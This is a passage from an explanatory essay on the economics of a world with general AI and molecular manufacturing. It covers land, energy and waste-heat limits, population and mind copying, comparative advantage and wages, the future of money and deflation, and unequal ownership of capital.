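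Knoll, Schularick and Steger, in *No Price Like Home*, traced house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, prices stayed roughly level until the middle of the twentieth century, then rose 3.3-fold between 1950 and 2012. Construction costs rose only 1.5-fold in those years. Records of land prices are rare, so the team inferred them, assuming that land makes up half the value of a home:

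rise in house price = (rise in land price)^0.5 × (rise in construction cost)^0.5

Land must have become about 7.5 times as expensive for house prices to rise 3.3-fold. By this estimate, higher land prices account for 84 per cent of the rise in house prices. That share is 76 per cent if land makes up only a quarter of a home's value, and 92 per cent if it makes up three-quarters. The inferred land prices closely matched recorded ones in the four countries where Knoll and colleagues could compare them.

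Cheap manufacturing would therefore reduce the part of the price that has risen least. Freitas thought that diamond-like materials might cut the cost of building a house to a tenth. If land and building each made up half the price of a $400,000 home, the building would then cost $20,000 and the home $220,000, assuming the price of land stayed the same. But Freitas expected people to spend much of the saving on larger houses with pools, lifts and greenhouses, and to use the rest to outbid each other for good sites. If buyers still had $400,000 to spend on the same home and wanted no extras, the price of the land would rise to $380,000 and the landowner would get the whole saving.

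That is the extreme case, because cheap building also increases the number of homes. Abbot and Malani (2025) point out in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that multi-storey buildings fit more housing on the same land, but the law often forbids them. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says that housing in New York and San Francisco costs several times as much to buy as to build, basically because of legal bans on building. Some of what buyers pay for land is therefore for scarce permission to build, which a government could grant more freely.

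General AI might also change which places are valuable. People without jobs would not need to live near an office, although they might still want to be near their friends or the sea. Land therefore limits how many people can live in a particular place much more than how many can have a good house.

### Energy

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (600 billion billion joules), 1.7 per cent more than in 2024. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts), or 2.3 kilowatts per person. Lindsey (2009), in *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, gives the sunlight that the Earth absorbs as about 240 watts per square metre. Over the planet's whole surface, this comes to

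240 × (5.1 × 10^14) ≈ 1.22 × 10^17 watts, or 122,000 terawatts

This is about 6,400 times present use, a level that energy use would reach in fewer than 13 doublings. At 1.7 per cent growth a year, use doubles every 41 years and would reach that level in about 520 years. If it doubled every year, in line with Binder's estimate for fully automated industry, it would take less than 13 years.

Land would run short first. Freitas calculated that thin solar panels on rural land might supply 12.5 watts per square metre, after allowing for night, cloud, the angle of the Sun and losses in conversion. At that yield, supplying all the energy the world uses today would take about 1.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mongolia. Supplying a hundred times as much would take slightly more than all the land on Earth. Better panels, or panels at sea, would raise this limit several times over.

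Freitas estimated that such panels could produce electricity for about 0.1 cents a kilowatt-hour, a hundredth of the usual price, but he doubted that buyers would save much. At the usual price, a $500 acre of vacant land could yield about $440,000 worth of electricity in ten years. He expected investors to bid up the land, or governments to impose tariffs, until most of the difference between the cost of production and the usual price had disappeared. Tariffs could do this, but land prices could not for long, because vacant land is plentiful and rival owners would undercut each other until the price of electricity fell.

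Shulman calculates that 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would give each person about a million watts. That could run 50,000 computers as efficient as a human brain, or 10,000 robots that each use as much power as a human body.

### Heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The rate of radiation rises with the fourth power of the Earth's temperature, so any added heat warms the planet until it loses heat as fast as it gains it. The effect is tiny at present. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put the heat from human energy use at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

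Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, calculated how much molecular machinery the planet could tolerate:

1. Climatologists had speculated that releasing 2 × 10^15 watts, about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight, might melt the polar ice caps. Freitas set his ceiling at 10^15 watts, or 1,000 terawatts, which he considered fairly generous.
2. He assumed that a cubic metre of working nanomachinery gives off 10^7 watts. The ceiling then allows 10^8 cubic metres, which would weigh about 10^11 kilograms.
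3. Divided among 10 billion people, this comes to about 10 kilograms each, running on 100 kilowatts.

The ceiling on global energy use is a matter of judgement. Using 10^15 watts would warm the Earth by about 0.6°C according to Balbi and Lingam's simple formula, which gives slightly less warming than detailed climate models. Freitas thought people might insist on a limit nearer 10^13 watts, which was the level of the 1990s and is just over half of what the world uses now.

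The 10 kilograms include only machinery that is running, since a diamond chair or an idle medical robot gives off no heat. If manufacturing becomes efficient, making goods need not use much of the allowance either, so heat will restrict computers and robots long before it restricts furniture. Over a year, 100 kilowatts comes to 877,000 kilowatt-hours. At the theoretical minimum of about 17 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, that would be enough to make more than 50,000 kilograms of goods per person, nearly 50 times each person's share of the output of Freitas's household nanofactory. With Freitas and Merkle's wasteful early assembler, it would be enough for less than one kilogram.

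Shulman's million watts per person is ten times Freitas's allowance. Solar power would narrow the gap in heat, since most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a black, perfectly efficient panel adds only 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power, by absorbing light that the planet would have reflected. A panel that converts a quarter of the light has to absorb four units to supply one, so it adds 1.2 units. A typical coal plant adds three, because it gives off two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025, *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*), and the electricity itself also becomes heat. Even with perfect panels, Shulman's budget would add about three times as much heat as Freitas allows and warm the planet by roughly 1.7°C.

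Freitas was too quick to reject giant sunshades in orbit. He thought they would devastate plants while hardly reducing the heat at the surface, but blocking 1 per cent of sunlight would offset about 1.2 × 10^15 watts, more than his whole ceiling, and plants would probably survive. Abbot and Malani make a better objection, which is that shades gain very little time if energy use keeps growing exponentially. Even blocking all sunlight would make room only for an equal amount of waste heat. If waste heat already matched sunlight, one more doubling would use up that room.

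### Materials

Molecular manufacturing would reduce the demand for rare elements because carbon's properties vary so much with the arrangement of its atoms. Diamond is hard and stiff, while graphite conducts electricity. A factory that controls the arrangement could often use carbon where engineers now choose a special metal. Even Hanson, who criticises much of Drexler's economics on Overcoming Bias, thinks Drexler is probably right about this.

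There is enough carbon to supply nanofactories. If 10 billion people each used 1,100 kilograms of all-carbon goods a year, the factories would need 11 billion tonnes of carbon annually. The global energy sector already releases nearly 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year as carbon dioxide, according to Energy Institute figures. Recycling old products would reduce the need for new carbon.

Small amounts of other elements could still be expensive. Freitas gives early-2000s prices of $110 a kilogram for silicon as a gas, $354 for phosphorus and $1,150 for germanium. A product that was 1 per cent silicon would cost an extra $1.10 a kilogram, which would double his estimated price for nanofactory goods. Silicon is abundant in sand, so most of its price must be for processing, which better machines could make cheaper. They could not do the same for gold, because its atoms are scarce. Carbon also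 cannot replace the phosphorus and nitrogen in food.

Robots built in ordinary factories would need far more metal. Murphy warns in *Limits to economic growth* that miners take the easiest deposits first, so past supplies of copper, cobalt and lithium are a poor guide to the future. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. The two views are compatible because poorer ore takes more energy and machinery per kilogram of metal, which could raise costs and slow the robots' doubling long before any metal ran out.

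### Room for abundance, but not for endless growth

Defenders of abundance reply that these ceilings are far above what people consume now. Hanson agrees that the limits on the Earth's productive capacity are many orders of magnitude away. Binder thinks a roughly tenfold increase in output would make everyone as well off as a wealthy American. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach about 200 terawatts, a fifth of Freitas's ceiling.

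Continued exponential growth is another matter.

| Ceiling | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Years at 1.7% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's heat limit | 53 | 5.7 | 235 | 6 |
| Shulman's million watts per person | 530 | 9 | 370 | 9 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,400 | 12.7 | 520 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 20 trillion | 44 | 1,800 | 44 |

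Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate a more alarming date in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in 67 years, and people would need the Sun's entire output 133 years after that. They take the 15 per cent from the recent growth in AI's electricity use and apply it to all energy use from the start. AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from its actual share would add at least 28 years. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain from a move into space.

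Shulman estimates that the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's energy and capacity to shed heat. Freitas describes a scheme that he says only an "uncritical optimist" would propose, in which one microscopic solar-powered machine lands on the Moon and copies itself daily. Within 82 days its descendants would cover the surface and generate 500 terawatts, about 26 times what the world now uses. But if people sent that power to the Earth, it would turn into heat and use up half of Freitas's ceiling.

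Escaping the heat limit requires moving work off Earth. Computing is best suited to this, because computers in orbit could send back results such as drug designs while releasing their heat into space. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied to American regulators to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Robots that cook or care for patients would have to stay near the people they serve.

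Even in space, growth eventually meets the speed of light. The energy within reach depends on the volume that a civilisation occupies, which grows with the cube of its radius. If the edge moves outward at the speed of light, *c*, the fastest possible growth rate at radius *X* is

*g* = 3*c*/*X*

If an economy could grow only in proportion to the volume of space it occupied, it could sustain growth of 1.7 per cent a year only until it reached a radius of about 176 light-years, even if it expanded in all directions at the speed of light. An economy that doubled every year could keep up that pace only to about 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

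Economists object that incomes can grow without more energy. Abbot and Malani split the growth of energy use from 1965 to 2020 into three parts, in per cent a year:

2.07 (energy) = 1.54 (population) + 1.73 (income per person) − 1.20 (efficiency)

If population stopped growing and the other two trends continued, energy use would rise by only 0.53 per cent a year. Waste heat would then make the Earth uninhabitable in 1,500 to 2,000 years rather than about 300. In the fuller model, small changes in the assumptions determine whether this happens within a few centuries or never happens.

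Murphy doubts that efficiency can improve for so long. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Curtis and Lugauer find that, in the very long run, output can grow only as fast as the heat released per unit of output falls. If that ratio falls by 0.4 per cent a year, their baseline rate, heat costs the economy less than 1 per cent of output in 2100 but 98 per cent in 2500. The 2500 figure is more a warning than a forecast, because their model assumes that nobody responds to the damage by investing more in prevention.

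Murphy also considers an economy in which the supply of physical goods stops growing when they make up half of it, while the rest grows fast enough for the whole to expand tenfold a century. Physical goods would fall to 5 per cent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200, so food and energy would be almost free. Murphy finds this absurd because one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. That would be a real danger if the supply barely covered people's needs. Buying it all up would be much harder if the supply were many times larger and had many owners. Tap water, for example, is essential but stays cheap in rainy countries.

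### Population

Even with a high ceiling on output, income per person may stay low because the population can also grow. If output and population both grew a thousandfold, average income would not change. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, expects a sudden arrival of molecular manufacturing to raise incomes enormously, but only "until population levels could catch up". He also thinks technology might improve slowly for thousands of years while income per person falls to subsistence, the least that people can live on, and stays there.

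Population could not quickly catch up with fully automated industry, which might double its output every year, while population doubles every 45 years at the average rate since 1965. But once output reached a ceiling, continued population growth would shrink each person's share. Suppose 10 billion people shared Freitas's 1,000 terawatts, or 100 kilowatts each, and the population then grew by 1 per cent a year. In about 380 years, each person's share would fall to today's 2.3 kilowatts. Settling other planets could only delay this, because the space that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than exponential reproduction, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *The industrial explosion*.

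Falling birth rates could keep population growth from reaching these limits. Abbot and Malani cite three major forecasts in which the world's population stops growing within decades and then shrinks. In their model, faster population growth can also postpone the heat limit, because larger populations produce more inventors. But the forecasts could be wrong if some groups keep having many children. If 1 per cent of the population grew by 2 per cent a year while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, the small group would outnumber the rest in about 230 years. This would not happen if enough of its children adopted their neighbours' habits, as the children of large families often have.

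Birth rates matter much less if minds can be copied. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines "ems", working copies of human brains that run on computers. Suppose running one costs $1 an hour and an accountant earns $50. A copy of a good accountant then makes a profit of $49 an hour, so copying continues until competition drives the wage down to about $1. Each copy then earns just enough to pay for its computer, and a human accountant who lives on wages earns no more.

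This argument assumes that copying costs little more than the hardware, that copies must earn enough to cover their running costs, that some minds are willing to be copied at such wages, and that nobody prevents it. It also assumes that the copies are people. If AI systems are only machines, with no wants or claims of their own, a wage of $1 an hour is just cheap labour, and adding more of them does not lower income per person. If they are people, the low wages that make goods abundant for humans also keep the copies poor.

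Physical limits on copying would slow this process but not stop it. Each copy needs its own computer, so the number of minds cannot double faster than the supply of computers. But starting from the present human population, it would take fewer than 13 doublings to reach 50 trillion minds, at which point Freitas's ceiling would leave each mind only the 20 watts it needs to run.

Governments could keep incomes higher by requiring anyone who makes a copy to give it enough property to live well. If every new mind had to start with a right to 100 kilowatts, the same ceiling would allow only 10 billion minds, including humans. The rule would have to apply everywhere, because a single country that allowed unrestricted copying could soon contain most of the world's minds.

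## Whether trade and money would disappear

Land, energy and the capacity to shed waste heat would stay limited, so people would still have some things worth trading. How much they traded would depend on which of today's reasons for trade survived.

### Why people trade

Economists give four main reasons why people trade. People have different resources, such as Chile's copper and Norway's gas. They have different skills, so a dentist buys bread and a baker pays for fillings. Many goods are cheaper to make in large numbers, so one factory can supply a continent with light bulbs. Buyers also like variety, so France and Germany sell each other cars.

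A household nanofactory would remove most of the advantage of large factories. Freitas's machine would make one chair at about the same cost per kilogram as a thousand chairs. Nobody would need a carpenter's skill to make the chair, because the machine would follow instructions.

Each buyer would still pay less for a design when more people bought it, because they would share the fixed cost. Designers would therefore want foreign customers, and people who like variety would import designs instead of cars. General AI would weaken both reasons for trade by making design cheap. It would also narrow differences in skill between countries, since they could all run the same software.

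Differences in resources could still give people a reason to trade. A household that makes 4,400 kilograms of goods a year has to take in roughly the same weight of raw material, plus the energy to process it.

In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, Drexler claims that countries would lose any vital interest in export markets "once imports and trade balances are no longer essential ...". Some countries could not meet that condition. At the solar yield that Freitas assumed, 12.5 watts per square metre, panels covering all of Singapore would supply about 1.5 kilowatts per person, less than the 2.3 kilowatts that the average person in the world already uses. Singapore would have to import energy and export something to pay for it.

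Hanson agrees with Drexler that molecular manufacturing would probably shorten supply chains and so reduce long-distance trade in physical goods. But in a mailing-list post in 2000, he doubted that trade would disappear. He wrote that people gain enormously from specialising, and that nobody gives away raw materials that are cheap to transport and process. He also said that open-source work made up a tiny share of software. That argument is much weaker now that open-source programs run most of the internet.

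### What people would still exchange

Even with a nanofactory in every home, people would have reasons to buy and sell at least seven things:

- Feedstock: households would need a source of carbon, and small amounts of elements such as silicon and phosphorus.
- Energy: sunny, empty countries could sell it to cloudy, crowded ones.
- Designs: some would be free, but people might pay for the newest or the best tested.
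- Computing power: a family could make its own computers, but might rent more for an afternoon than it could power or cool at home.
- Land: nobody can copy a plot on a headland.
- Services: some people would still want a human teacher, nurse or musician.
- Risk: a family that loses its house in a landslide can remake the furniture but not the plot, so it would still want insurance.

Freitas calculated how household nanofactories, introduced over 20 years, would change American consumer spending. Durable goods would fall from 12.8 per cent of spending in 2005 to 0.1 per cent, and non-durable goods from 29 per cent to 4.4 per cent, while services would rise from 58.2 per cent to 95.5 per cent. He assumed that people would buy the same quantities as before and that the price of services would keep rising by 4 per cent a year, so the calculation describes nanofactories without general AI. If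 AI also made most services cheap, land and energy would take a larger share of spending.

Trade between countries could shrink much more than local trade, because physical goods make up roughly three-quarters of international trade and many services, such as haircuts, have to be provided in person.

### The hearing-aid test

Hearing aids provide the closest real test of these predictions. In the mid-2000s, manufacturers took fewer than 500 days to switch to 3D printing for the custom-shaped shell that fits in the ear, which cut production from nine steps to three. Many people expected 3D printing to let customers make goods locally, and a 2017 report by the bank ING suggested it could eliminate up to 40 per cent of world trade by 2040.

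In *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*, Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2019) compared how exports of hearing aids and of similar high-tech instruments changed after 2007, using data from 117 countries between 1995 and 2016. If exports of the other instruments had doubled while exports of hearing aids tripled, they would have attributed the extra 50 per cent to printing.

Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta also used synthetic control. For each of 33 countries, they combined its exports of other instruments into a series that had matched its hearing-aid exports before the switch, then measured how far the two diverged afterwards. The final version of their study (2022) used differences in when producers switched.

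| Measure | Estimated effect of 3D printing |
|---|---|
| Exports, compared with similar instruments | +58% |
| Imports, compared with similar instruments | +104% |
| Exports, synthetic control | +56% |
| Exports, using the timing of each producer's switch | about +80% |

All four estimates point in the same direction, but the synthetic-control result is not conclusive. Placebo tests applied the same method to products that had not switched to printing, and 12 per cent of them showed an effect at least as large. None of the methods can fully rule out some other change that helped hearing aids in particular at about the same time, such as better electronics. But such a change would have to be very large to hide a collapse in trade.

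Hearing aids became better and cheaper, so more people bought them and trade in them rose. The average price of hearing aids imported into the United States fell by about 25 per cent after 2007. Among Americans over 70 with hearing loss, the share who used a hearing aid had been flat at about 26 per cent but rose to 32 per cent by 2013.

Hearing aid production did not move to the customer because producers needed scanners, software and technicians who could fit the electronics into each shell, as well as a printer that cost about $150,000. Six companies controlled about 99 per cent of the market. Hearing aids are also so light that shipping them costs little. But production did spread to more countries. The share of the three largest exporting countries fell from 65 to 52 per cent as China, Mexico and Vietnam expanded.

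The result is weaker for other products. Freund and colleagues looked at 35 groups of goods that manufacturers can partly print and found that exports rose by only about 6 per cent. Light goods such as spectacles gained most, while imports of heavy ones, mainly machinery, fell. These figures are rough because the team had to assume every group switched to printing in 2007, and some had hardly switched. But the pattern makes sense, since local production saves more on a 98-kilogram machine tool than on a 52-gram pair of glasses.

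Unlike a hearing-aid printer, a household nanofactory would make the whole product, including the electronics, and a family could afford one. UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade* acknowledges that the rise in trade might not last if printers became accessible to local producers or consumers. The hearing-aid study is therefore good evidence that flexible machines don't always bring production closer to the buyer, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a nanofactory in every home. It is probably a better guide to the early years of an industrial explosion, when robots would still work in large factories and cheaper goods could increase shipping.

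### Trading with an AI that is better at everything

People might still have work to sell even if general AI could do every job better. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. A person has a comparative advantage in work that she can do at a lower opportunity cost than her trading partner, even if she is worse at it.

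Suppose an AI system can produce 40 designs or give 20 lessons in an hour, while a teacher can produce one design or give four lessons. The AI is better at both, but its owner forgoes two designs for each lesson it gives, while the teacher forgoes only a quarter of a design for each of hers. The table shows what happens if both start by splitting the hour equally between the two tasks and the teacher then stops designing.

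| | Designs | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division: AI | 20 | 10 |
| Equal division: teacher | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20.5** | **12** |
| Teacher only teaches: AI | 24 | 8 |
| Teacher only teaches: teacher | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **24** | **12** |

The number of lessons stays the same, and the number of designs rises by 3.5. Both sides gain if the AI's owner pays the teacher between a quarter of a design and two designs per lesson. At two designs per lesson, she earns eight designs an hour, which is what the AI can produce in the 12 minutes it would need to teach the four lessons she teaches in that hour. Her wage therefore depends on the cost of the computing power she saves, as in Restrepo's model.

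The AI still gives most of the lessons. Restrepo likewise expects general AI to do some of every kind of essential work. If AI made only bread and people made only wine, he argues, more computing power would bring more and more bread but no more wine. He explains that AI making both is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which requires only one of two trading partners to specialise. A much larger partner makes both goods and sets their relative price, and the smaller one specialises.

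These gains exist only while AI capacity is limited. If the AI had idle hours, its owner could use them for all 12 lessons without giving up any designs, and the teacher's help would be worth nothing. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that the limits on people and AI, time and computing power respectively, are different enough to keep people in work.

But a gain from trade can be too small to live on. In an eight-hour day the teacher earns at most 64 designs, or 1.6 hours of the AI's output. Suppose the land and energy needed to feed her for a day could instead run the AI for one hour. If AI owners bid for that land and energy, her food costs an hour of the AI's output, or 40 designs, which she can afford. If engineers then make the AI ten times as energy-efficient, the same land and energy could run it for ten hours, and her food costs 400 designs. Her wage now covers less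 than a sixth of that, even though she still has a comparative advantage in teaching and the AI's owner still gains by hiring her.

### Smith and Barnett on wages

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, made the optimistic case. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work in an hour, while a human doctor could do $200 worth. If the same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of engineering in that hour, using it for medicine would forgo $1,000. The human doctor would therefore keep her patients, even though the AI was five times as productive at her job.

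Many technologists replied that Smith didn't understand how cheap computing would become. Smith answered that more AI makes society richer, which increases the demand for AI, so its opportunity cost never falls to zero. He thought people might even earn much more than they do now. If average output reached $10 million per person, few would object to paying $2,000 to see a doctor.

In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive but stop rising, which supports the first part of this answer but not the second. For example, patients won't pay a human doctor $2,000 if they can rent enough computing power for an equally good appointment at $50.

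Smith recognised that his argument could fail, and gave horses as an example. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made it more profitable to use city land and human effort for something other than stables. People and AI both need energy, so if chips were easy to make, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith thought this unlikely, partly because governments would step in and partly because chips are so hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of computing power.

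Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argued that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. He wrote output as

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

where *A* is technology, *L* labour (people and AI together), *K* machinery and buildings, and *W* land or any other resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to one, and in a competitive market the wage is what one more worker adds to output. If AI multiplies *L* faster than firms can build railways and factories, each worker has less equipment and the wage falls. With *a* at 0.6, for example, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would cut the wage to 16 per cent of its old level.

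AI could also help build the railways and factories, so Barnett considers what happens when labour and machinery grow together. The table shows the results for exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with technology and land unchanged.

| Growth of labour and machinery | Output | Wage, measured in output | Wage, measured in land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 63-fold | 63% of old level | 1% of old level |
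| 1,000,000-fold | 250,000-fold | 25% of old level | 0.0001% of old level |

Measured in goods in general, the wage falls slowly, and better technology could easily offset the fall. In the first row, a 58 per cent improvement would be enough. Measured in land, the wage falls exactly as fast as labour grows, and better technology doesn't help because it raises rents by the same proportion as wages. Whether workers could feed themselves would therefore depend on how much land a meal needed. Nanofactories would help a great deal, because the food they made would need some energy and raw material but no field.

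Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that there is about a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100, though he does not derive these figures from his equation. Even if wages fell that far, people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity, so the estimates are not forecasts of living standards.

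Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. When Smith republished his essay two years later, he stressed that he had only ever said well-paid jobs were possible. They depended on a limit that applied to AI but not to people, and he now favoured laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. The two still disagree about what will limit AI. Smith's argument works if the limit is chips, while Barnett's works if it is land and energy. Self-replicating machines would make chips easy to produce, so Smith's case for high wages is weakest in the world that believers in abundance predict.

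Other writers have mostly agreed with Barnett's reasoning. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of their present pay. The discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* cites present-day Africa, where about 20 per cent of people are undernourished even though comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

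Ricardo's theory also assumes that working together takes no time or effort. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that this and the theory's other simplifying assumptions break down once AI is strong enough. The teacher saves 12 minutes of AI time an hour, so if the AI spent 15 minutes an hour scheduling her lessons and checking her work, its owner would do better without her.

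*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models this problem with firms in which people are better at the tasks themselves but AI systems coordinate better with each other. Each person added to a large firm makes coordination harder. Once AI coordinates well enough, large AI firms undercut every firm that employs people, and wages fall to whatever people can get outside those jobs. The example is constructed and isn't a forecast, but it shows that wages could fall even while people are still better at part of the work.

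### What people would need money for

In Gudmundsson (2026), *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?*, the Lund University economist Fredrik NG Andersson responds to Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036. He says the idea is worth taking seriously but the date is much easier to question. Money is largely a response to scarcity, he says, so its role would change if scarcity fell radically. But robots cannot create unlimited land in central Stockholm, and not everyone who wants a Van Gogh can have one, so somebody would still have to decide who gets such things.

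A city could allocate scarce flats without money, by queue or lottery. But a lottery would give some sea views to people who would rather live near the opera. If the winners may swap, they are trading, and swapping is awkward without money because each person has to find someone who has what she wants and wants what she has. Barter among a thousand scarce goods also involves 499,500 exchange rates, whereas with money each good needs only one price.

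Abundance would make barter easier by leaving fewer scarce goods to trade, and AI could search for chains of swaps that no person would find. A running record of what each person has given and received would still help. A society might use credits for energy or computing power instead of dollars, but credits that people can earn, save and spend are a form of money.

People also use money to settle debts. Someone who signs a 30-year mortgage in 2026 will still owe 20 years of payments in 2036. A bank that believed Musk would have little reason to make the loan, since it would be trading money that can buy things now for money that would hardly matter later. Lenders still offer such mortgages, which suggests that few expect his prediction to come true.

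Finally, money lets people save for the future. A worker of 40 cannot stockpile the nursing care or electricity she will need at 80, but she can save to buy them. In a very rich economy, she might prefer to hold land or shares in a power company and sell them later. Musk's advice not to save for retirement is risky because someone who follows it may be poor in old age if he is wrong, while someone who saves unnecessarily gives up only a little spending.

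Money could still become much less important in daily life, which is the most defensible version of Musk's claim. If food, clothes and medical care cost almost nothing, running out of money would no longer endanger anyone's health, and most people might think about prices only when they moved house. Even if money survives, Andersson expects large changes such as shorter working hours or a basic income.

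### Falling prices and debt

Deflation, a general fall in prices, could cause trouble before an economy reached that point if it happened rapidly. Someone who owes $200,000 and earns $50,000 a year owes four years' income. If all prices and incomes halve, she still owes $200,000, which is now eight years' income. If only the price of furniture fell, her income would stay the same and buy more.

Freitas estimated how much deflation household nanofactories would cause in the United States, based on his forecasts of falling prices for goods and rising prices for services. He then calculated how much new money the government would have to hand out to offset the deflation.

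| Time for every household to get a nanofactory | Change in consumer prices with no response | New money needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | +1.4% a year | $200 billion a year |
| 10 years | −0.8% a year | $365 billion a year |
| 1 year | −33.5% | $3.3 trillion, once |

If the transition took 20 years, prices would still rise, but more slowly, because most spending already goes on services. If it took one year, which Freitas considered unrealistically fast, prices would fall about as severely as they did during the Great Depression. To offset that fall, the government would have to send every American about $11,600, increasing the money supply by half. The American money supply also grew by half between 1942 and 1944, when inflation was only 4 per cent a year, though price controls helped to hold it down. In 1862–63 the amount of currency rose by 61 per cent, and prices rose by 23 per cent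 a year.

The new money would hold average prices steady by raising the prices of other things as chairs became cheaper. If goods made up 5 per cent of spending, a rise of only about 1 per cent in the price of services would offset a 20 per cent fall in the price of goods. Freitas also counted on rising house prices to compensate many of the workers who lost their jobs, but this would not help the 31 per cent of American households that did not own a home.

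General AI would make the task much larger, because services would become cheap too. If all consumer prices were on course to fall a hundredfold over 20 years, they would drop by about 21 per cent a year. To keep them level, the government would have to increase the money supply by about 26 per cent a year, assuming that people spent each dollar as often as before. The government could issue that much money, but it would have to judge the amount correctly while output was changing faster than ever before. Freitas warned that large and fast enough money flows could break the financial system, but he did not know how large they would have to be.

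## Who would own the machines and who would have access

If people still need money to buy goods, low prices won't help those who have none. A family without ten cents can't buy a ten-cent shirt, even if the factory could easily make a million more.

Most families get their money by working. If wages fell to almost nothing, they would need either property, such as shares, land or computing power, or payments from the government or charity.

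The futurist Martin Ford argues that if jobs no longer give people money to spend, they will need another source of income or demand will fall. Mureithi (2026) supports this view in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, noting that businesses lose customers when households have less to spend. Losing customers would hurt a firm that sells shirts, but the owner of a robot factory could have it build yachts or a space station for himself. Total output could then keep growing even if people without property bought nothing.

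Americans own shares in public companies very unequally, according to 2023 figures in Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if all income came from dividends, divided the same way as the shares.

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks owned | Income compared with the average | Growth needed to reach today's average |
|---|---|---|---|
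| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times | None |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times | None |
| Next 40% | 6% | 15% | 7-fold |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 2% | 50-fold |

An economy that doubled every year would grow 50-fold in less than six years. But 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and people without shares would receive no dividends from that growth. Many of them own homes, which make up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel doubt that homes would gain much value, because an ordinary house in Kansas City does not help produce robots or energy.

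### Why the gap could keep widening

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute a great deal, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. When owners accumulated more equipment than workers could use, the return on it fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit.

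Suppose one family has $10 million and another has $1 million, and both earn 20 per cent a year. The richer family saves 80 per cent of its income and the poorer one 40 per cent, so their wealth grows by 16 and 8 per cent a year. After 30 years, the richer family is about 85 times as wealthy as the other, up from 10 times. The poorer family's wealth has also risen tenfold, so the gap can widen without anyone becoming poorer.

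Rich investors can also buy into young private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel expect the private share to keep rising, because outsiders find it hard to value a firm whose main asset is secret technology.

They expect a similar gap between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones by giving better equipment to workers who had little. If robots did the work, a large workforce would no longer attract investment. Some poor countries could sell minerals or energy, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

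### Replies from economists

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent. Capital keeps accumulating only while new machines earn enough to make saving worthwhile. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year because better hardware comes out, and savers want another 3 per cent for waiting, a new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year. Albrecht doubts that returns could stay that high forever.

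He is probably right about "forever", because land, energy and heat would eventually limit growth. But owners could receive nearly all income long before then. If labour still earned 10 per cent of income, shared equally, and the rest went to shareholders as in the table, people in the poorest half would on average receive about 12 per cent of the mean income. Once land and energy limited growth, much of the income would go to their owners.

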